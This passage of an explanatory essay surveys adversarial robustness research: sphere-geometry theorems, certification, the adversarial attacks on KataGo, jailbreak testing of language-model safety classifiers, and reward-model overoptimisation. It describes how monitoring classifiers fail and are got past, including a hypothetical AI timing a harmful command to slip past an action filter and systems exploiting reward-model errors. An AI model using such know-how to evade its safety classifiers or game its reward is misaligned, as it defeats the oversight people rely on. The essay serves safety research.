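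Picking a good answer can be much easier than classifying every answer. In one of the paper's examples, numbered answers are good up to a cut-off that varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, and the model offers only the two answers on either side of it. Training a good/bad classifier on other prompts doesn't reveal the new cut-off, so using the classifier to choose between the two answers is wrong about half the time. Taking the lower-numbered answer always works and needs no labels. A graded score that fell as the number rose would also work, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded scores are enough in general. A system that only has to choose well among several answers may therefore not need the complete good/bad classifier that Alexander asked for.

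But the theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to the known class, that people never mislabel an answer, and that later prompts and answers come from the same source as the training data. The last assumption fails if developers then train the model to write answers that win the comparisons. Assuming the wrong form of model may also increase the number of examples needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) reports that the number preference learning needs jumps discontinuously when the assumed model of preferences is wrong in any way.

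### Why rare errors can be close to ordinary inputs

A classifier's last few errors might do little harm if they were all on inputs that no system would reach. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple task to find out where such errors are. A network had to decide whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points.

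The researchers then searched for errors deliberately. They took a random point on the inner sphere and moved it in small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the penalty for wrong answers in training. After each step they put the point back on the sphere, so the correct answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart, so the errors were much closer to random points than random points were to each other. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

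This happens because almost all of the surface of a 500-dimensional unit sphere is near its equator, whichever direction counts as north. A random point's height above or below the equator is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Suppose the errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. The edge of the cap is then at a height of about 0.10, within about 0.10 of a typical point. A cap keeps errors as far as possible from other points on average, so the same amount of error in any other arrangement would be at least as close.

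Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for every possible classifier on the spheres. If $\mu$ is the error rate on the inner sphere and $n$ the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a billion gives 0.27. A ten-million-fold drop in the error rate moves the errors less than three times as far away. Networks of three different designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to the limit wherever the researchers could measure their error rates.

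On this task, a network can avoid the limit if its error rate is exactly zero. The researchers built a network with a structure suited to spheres, so they could check its whole boundary from 500 numbers. When trained on the full supply of points, it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on only a million, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 numbers were wrong. For a typical point the wrong numbers balanced each other out, but an attacker could search for a point where they didn't.

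The researchers also started this network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, and a perfect classifier doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) solves the same task using the distances between data points. Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. A small change to a point doesn't remove this difference, so a classifier based on it is nearly perfect even under attack. Both solutions depend on building knowledge of the spheres into the method.

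### Are such errors inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extend the argument to any classifier and to data spread over a sphere or a cube (images fit in a cube because every pixel has a value between 0 and 1). Their main assumption is that the data are not too concentrated in any one region. For a class that covers no more than half the sphere according to the classifier, the probability that a random member is either misclassified or within distance $\varepsilon$ of an input that gets a different verdict is at least

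$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

$V$ is the highest density of the class divided by the density of data spread evenly over the whole sphere. If two classes each cover half of a 500-dimensional sphere evenly, $V$ is 2, and the probability at a distance of 0.2 is above 99.99%.

Real images are much more concentrated than this. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, so $V$ or its equivalent for the cube can be enormous and the theorem may guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that adding dimensions is not enough to make images easier to attack. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions but doesn't make the digit fundamentally easier to attack, relative to the size of the image. They also found that small photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with nearly the same number of dimensions, which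 they attribute to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the way of measuring a change.

For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry allows errors to be much farther from ordinary digits than a trained network's errors are. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was at an average distance of 6.59 from ordinary digits. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

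The theorems also assume that the classifier gives every input a definite label. They may not apply to a classifier that can output "don't know", although an attacker could then push many ordinary inputs into that category. A safety filter can treat "don't know" as a rejection, so such an attack would make the filter less useful but wouldn't get a bad action through.

Human perception is a possible counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low, though not zero, error rate. If the theorems applied to every classifier of natural images, they would apply to people too, but people are not fooled by the tiny changes that fool networks. Natural images therefore probably don't meet the theorems' assumptions for changes that small. The paper suggests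 that a robust classifier may exist but take too much computation to find.

The evidence from people has two weaknesses. Researchers can use a network's internal workings to calculate which change will fool it, but they can't do this with a brain, so people have never faced an equally strong attack. And in these experiments the correct label is whatever people see in the image, which makes people robust partly by definition.

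### More data and fragile cues

Errors may also remain because robustness needs more data than accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin. Each coordinate gives only weak evidence about which cloud a point belongs to. With moderate noise, a single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly, because errors in thousands of coordinates mostly cancel out.

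An attacker who can shift every coordinate by a small amount $\varepsilon$ can make those errors add up instead. Averaging more examples reduces the errors, and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough to resist the attack, up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better on this task. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, multiplying the number of dimensions $d$ by 100 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 10.

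The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each one before classification undoes small shifts, and the extra data is no longer needed. This may be why adversarial training worked much better on handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white, than on photographs. In the 2018 experiments, adversarial training reached about 90% accuracy under attack on digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, although the network had fitted almost all of its training images even under attack.

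In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation. They argue that images contain patterns that really do predict the correct label, but that a tiny change to the image can reverse these patterns. People don't notice them, but a network uses them because its training rewards anything that improves accuracy.

To test this, the researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. The whole collection seemed mislabelled to people, who might see a dog in a picture labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible changes must have carried information about the classes. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the photographs to keep only the patterns that an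 adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust network.

The experiments show that fragile cues are one cause of adversarial examples, but Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether these cues are useful features.

A classifier of actions could pick up fragile cues in the same way, because labels record which actions are bad but not why. If most of the harmful commands in the training data happened to come from late-night sessions, the time of day would help predict the label. An AI system could then get a harmful command accepted by waiting until morning.

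*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more recent theory, based on how networks store features. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, which together can switch on a feature that shouldn't be active.

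Gorton and Lewis found that in tiny networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap between features made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they measured overlap indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability to these attacks but not necessary.

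*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two theories. In a similar tiny network, adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that Elimadi had designed to be fragile. But Elimadi did this by making them 30 times weaker than the others, so it isn't surprising that adversarial training removed them. Researchers still don't agree on a single explanation, and several of these causes may operate together.

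### What a formal certificate proves

Certification replaces the search for errors with a proof that there are none in a defined region. For a given input $x$ and radius $r$, a certificate proves that the classifier gives the same verdict on every input within distance $r$ of $x$. One method is to limit how fast the classifier's score can change. Suppose the classifier accepts inputs with a score above zero, and moving an input by one unit of distance changes the score by at most $L$. If $s(x)$ is positive, the classifier must accept everything closer to $x$ than

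$$r = \frac{s(x)}{L}$$

A score of 2 and a limit of 4 give a radius of 0.5. Other methods calculate a simple shape that contains every output the network could produce from the region, then check that all of it is on one side of the boundary. The certified radius is often smaller than the true one because finding the nearest error exactly is intractable in general.

Developers don't always need to design a special network for this. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) turns an ordinary accurate classifier into one with a proven guarantee. On the concentric spheres, however, the distance the new classifier can guarantee is smaller than the best possible. Shafahi and colleagues note that early certification methods considered only robustness on the training examples, and that this robustness often failed to carry over to new examples.

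Certifying each new input as it arrives would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't cover all possible inputs in advance. Covering the 500-dimensional sphere would take more than $10^{370}$ certified regions of radius 0.18.

A certificate also shows only that the verdict stays the same across the region. If the classifier is wrong about $x$ and the correct answer is the same nearby, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong throughout the region. Researchers who certify image classifiers assume that a tiny change to the pixels never changes what the picture shows. That assumption is usually safe, but a similar one is hard to find for actions, because changing one character of a command can change what it destroys. An AI system also doesn't have to stay near an approved action.

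To prove that a classifier is right about every action, developers would need a correct formal definition of "bad". Human judgments can't serve as that definition because they cover only the actions people have judged. If developers use a second classifier as the definition, they can at most prove that the two classifiers agree, and the second may have failures of its own. Redwood could not have proved its classifier right about every action, because no program can check for injuries.

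Engineers can still prove narrower properties that they know how to define. For example, they might prove that an agent's commands can never change a file outside one folder. Such a proof could cover all $10^{470}$ possible 100-token commands, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's changes inside the folder were good.

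## Do larger models, more computing power and repeated repair remove the failures?

Even without a guarantee, failures might become so rare or so hard to find that they no longer matter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that people working on AI safety have often expected this to happen on its own as AI systems become more capable. Redwood's classifier was too small to test that expectation. Other researchers have tested it on images, the board game Go and text, with larger models, more computing power and repeated repair.

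### Images

Researchers have studied this problem longest in image classifiers. In the most common test, an attacker may change each colour value in a small CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. A model's robust accuracy is the share of photographs it still classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of about 74%, when the best ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. It also measures how robust accuracy rises with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

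Part of that ceiling comes from the test itself, because some of the changes to the photographs made the original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered photographs that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also level off near 90%. The errors between 74% and 90% are real, though, and they concluded that scaling up enough to remove them would be impractical.

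Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, was more pessimistic in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, and that progress on CIFAR-10 had nearly stopped after 2020. He also showed a defence from that year's leading security conference. Its model was 92% accurate on ordinary photographs, but its accuracy under attack fell to 5% when he changed one character in the attack code.

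Scale has helped more on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger and more varied photographs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 model with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, that classified 71% of photographs correctly under attack and 83.9% without one. FAR.AI's essay reported 43% under attack for a leading method a year or so earlier, with the same limit on how far each pixel could change. This is a large improvement, but the newer model still failed on 29% of photographs under attack. These tests also allow only tiny changes. The essay found no effective defence, outside toy problems, against attackers who can submit any image.

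### The attack on KataGo

Robustness looks easier to achieve in Go. The best programs are far stronger than any human, a player has a limited set of legal moves, and the programs train against an opponent from the start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

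KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. Training the first version took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. That version learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker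 lost its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of these games, KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker isn't a strong player, and human amateurs beat it.

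People can use the same weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start. Most observers had still expected him to lose, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

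Deeper search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won most games. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which this kind of attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

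In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later networks and two defences of their own. They found a new attacker against every version. The table gives results for attacks that capture a ring of stones. The figure for the December 2023 network with deeper search comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the project.

| Version of KataGo or similar program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
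|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, before repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network, before repair | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 network | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network with a transformer design | 65,536 | 78% |

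The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so they don't show a steady trend. For example, the May 2024 network had received more repair than the one before it, but it also faced a new attacker.

The December 2023 network had another weakness. An attacker trained with 6% of KataGo's compute got it to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Deeper search defended better against this attack than against the ring attacks. A human player can easily avoid both mistakes.

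Tseng and colleagues repaired KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the repaired KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it kept beating the earlier attackers. But the final attacker, trained with 26% as much compute as the final KataGo network, still won 42% of games against that network when it used deep search.

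A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the network's compute. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and more training didn't help. The first attacker on the unrepaired KataGo had quickly progressed from beating shallow search to beating deep search, so the repairs had made a reliable attack harder to find.

The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People find these differences small and each variant about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one variant helped little against the next. One possible cause was the type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to an attacker trained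 to beat it, so the local design can't be the whole explanation. They now suspect the practice games, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

The compute figures are more hopeful. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and during the nine rounds Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. A faster way to generate many different attacks might therefore produce a much stronger defence. Finding attacks was also the bottleneck for Redwood.

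KataGo has changed since these experiments. Its developers released their first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for the main training run in August. They describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether an attacker can still beat them.

### Larger language models

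Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer possible changes, but he warned that researchers would find it much harder to tell whether a defence worked. He could check a defence for image classifiers in two days because he could calculate the most damaging change to each pixel. Nobody had an equally reliable method for language models, or a formula for deciding whether an answer is dangerous.

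In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided the second difficulty by studying classifiers, where success is easy to score. They used two families of language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam, comparing passwords and judging whether an AI system's replies were harmless. An automatic attack took an input that the model had classified correctly and searched for a short piece of text that would change the verdict when added to it.

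Increasing size alone protected models on some tasks but not others. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

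Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power in total. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

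The protection also worked against a weaker attack of a different type. Mainly in larger models, it still worked when the attacker placed the added text near the end of the input instead of at the very end. But it did not reliably protect any model when the text came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then compared the costs for the two sides. Let $D$ be the computing power a developer spends on adversarial training and $A$ the computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate. On the spam task, the relationship for a model of a given size was roughly

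$$A = c\,D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

where $c$ is a constant for that model. Because $s$ is below 1, doubling the developer's spending less than doubles the attacker's costs. If $s$ were 0.7, for instance, spending 100 times as much on defence would make the attack only 25 times as expensive. The attacker gains ground if both sides' budgets grow at the same rate. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, added that defence also started from a worse position, costing orders of magnitude more than attack.

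The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence, because a developer trains the model once and the attacker has to search again for each input. Larger models also shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually need less computing power than attack if this trend continued, but the largest model they trained in this way, with 11.6 billion parameters, was too small to show it.

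### More time to reason

A developer can also use more computing power for each answer by letting a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it replies. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this made two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not warn the models about the attacks.

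On tasks with a clear right answer, extra reasoning often pushed attacks' success rates towards zero. This happened when attackers tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and in most tests where a web page contained hostile instructions. For a fixed amount of reasoning, a stronger attack still succeeded more often. A few attacks became more successful at first as reasoning increased, apparently because a model that had barely reasoned couldn't follow what the attacker wanted.

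For requests for harmful information, however, an automatic attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker could rewrite a request to seek information with both harmless and harmful uses, and the model's rules might then allow an answer that the grader counted as a failure. They compare the model to a judge and its rules to a law, because more time helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't fix a law with loopholes.

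A reasoning model used as a classifier to sort actions into good and bad may apply a clear definition of "bad" well, even to unusual actions. But when people disagree about a case, the model can't work out whose verdict developers want just by reasoning more.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the middle three levels. When they reused attacks that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The extra reasoning doubled the attackers' work, as adversarial training had for Redwood.

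Two later papers found that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the circumstances. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the benefit for smaller, openly available models, but found that more reasoning made models less robust if the intermediate steps were accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, such as after training on attacked examples (adversarial training). Reasoning and adversarial training may therefore work better together than the separate experiments suggest.

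Even the best models of late 2026 are less consistent than their single-try accuracy suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. The error rate thus rose from at most 4% to 14% without a serious search for failures. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text.

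### Safeguards in use

The best evidence about modern classifiers comes from the ones that companies use to stop their models from helping people make weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to build them without asking people to label every example. The company wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, describing permitted and forbidden types of content. A language model then produced many example requests and answers for each type, including versions in other languages and styles. Anthropic trained one classifier on these examples to screen users' requests and another to screen answers as the model writes them. The second can stop an answer partway through.

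Using a model to write training examples from a set of rules makes labels cheap, and if a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. But the classifiers can learn mistakes from the rules or the model.

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype. None found a single approach that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, this version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

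The company then opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one of them using the same approach on every level. That is about 925 hours for each complete success. This isn't directly comparable to the 26 minutes for Redwood's classifier, because Redwood's attackers could see the scores and needed only one bad sentence.

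*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's next version. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. A first check uses the main model's internal activity to screen every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. This takes about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the company's full conversation classifier on everything. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

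These classifiers show that developers can make failures much harder for people to find while refusing fewer harmless requests. But they cover only a few dangerous subjects, for which a company can write fairly clear rules. The rate of one success in 198,000 attempts applies only to those testers. Even at that rate, a million attempts during training would find about five weaknesses.

### FAR.AI's forecast

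In March 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. The essay's main concern was the first few years of powerful AI, because many plans for making AI safe rely on other AI systems that could be exploited.

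The essay used "solved" to mean only that nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition allows for an attacker who can always trick an AI system into giving away 10% more in a trade. It also allows for one who can temporarily divert most of the system's resources, provided the damage isn't permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of tricks. This standard is much weaker than Alexander's requirement and closer to the permissive reading of "zero".

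The essay also compared AI systems with major operating systems, which almost certainly still contain serious flaws that most attackers can no longer find. AI systems were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit in comparison. That gap has narrowed for the weapons safeguards, which now take skilled people hundreds of hours to break. But flaws in AI systems seem harder to repair. A programmer who understands a software flaw can often remove it completely, whereas KataGo's developers trained it against the ring attack for more than a year and new variants still worked.

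Cryptography sets a much higher standard. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try and adds almost no work for the user. In the spam experiment, the developer had to double an already large training budget, and even that less than doubled the attacker's work. A cipher's designers also know exactly what counts as a break, while developers of a good/bad classifier often can't define a failure precisely. Even in cryptography, most security depends on the unproved assumption that no attacker has a shortcut.

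The 20% estimate looks optimistic almost four years later. The best argument for it was that robustness might improve with general ability. In most of these experiments it did, but general ability has grown much faster. The essay called a solution within a decade unlikely, given the progress of the previous decade, and anyone who expects transformative AI sooner than that should put the first case below 20%. The evidence is less useful for dividing the remaining probability between "later" and "never". KataGo's repairs and the newer safeguards both made attacks harder, but a determined search still finds some that work.

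## What happens when an AI system is trained against an imperfect classifier?

The people who attacked KataGo and the weapons safeguards were looking for failures. An AI system trained on a classifier's score will find failures too, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the system writes several answers to the same prompt and a reward model scores each one. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. If the reward model scores a bad answer above average, the algorithm makes that answer more likely. The next batch then contains more answers like it, which the algorithm also reinforces.

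Training against the classifier also reinforces good answers. Early in training, these are far more common than answers that exploit the classifier's errors, so quality usually improves at first.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. The system writes $n$ answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. One answer in 10,000 exploits an error. Its true quality is −5, but the reward model gives it a score of 10, so it wins whenever it appears. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/10,000 and $a_n$ is the average of the best of $n$ draws from the bell curve, the average true quality of the chosen answer is

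$$Q(n) = (1-\varepsilon)^n a_n - 5\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]$$

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Divergence from the original system | Chance that an error wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 3.9% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 7.7 | −1.7 |
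| 100,000 | 10.51 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

True quality peaks at around 400 answers and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A developer who could see only the score would think the system was still improving. Making the error ten times rarer would move the peak to about 3,000 answers but raise peak quality only from 2.7 to about 3.3.

The second column measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the system would have written otherwise. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, then average over the answers that the new process produces. For best-of-n sampling, the result is

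$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an original answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If there are no ties, the rank $u$ of the best of $n$ answers has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$, which is $\log n + (n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That average is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It grows slowly with $n$, reaching only about 10.5 when choosing from 100,000 answers.

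### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as it is optimised against a reward model would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

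The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A higher $\alpha$ means more improvement from optimisation, and a higher $\beta$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

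Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same score, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

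When the system under training had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

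Random noise can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both following bell curves with an average of zero. Among answers with a proxy score of $s$, the average true quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of any rise in the score reflects better answers. The developer overestimates the improvement, but more optimisation never makes the answers worse. Quality can fall only if the proxy's errors on extreme answers differ from its errors on ordinary ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline in quality.

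### How much further do more labels let training go?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. People compare $M$ pairs of answers, and a share $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any new prompt. If the system may diverge from the original by at most $K$, its average improvement is at most

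$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The reasoning is similar to that for best-of-n sampling. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ distinct answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the labels contain no information that could justify optimizing further.

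Since the divergence of best-of-n sampling is close to $\log n - 1$, the number of answers worth sampling grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, $M$. The benefit grows much more slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

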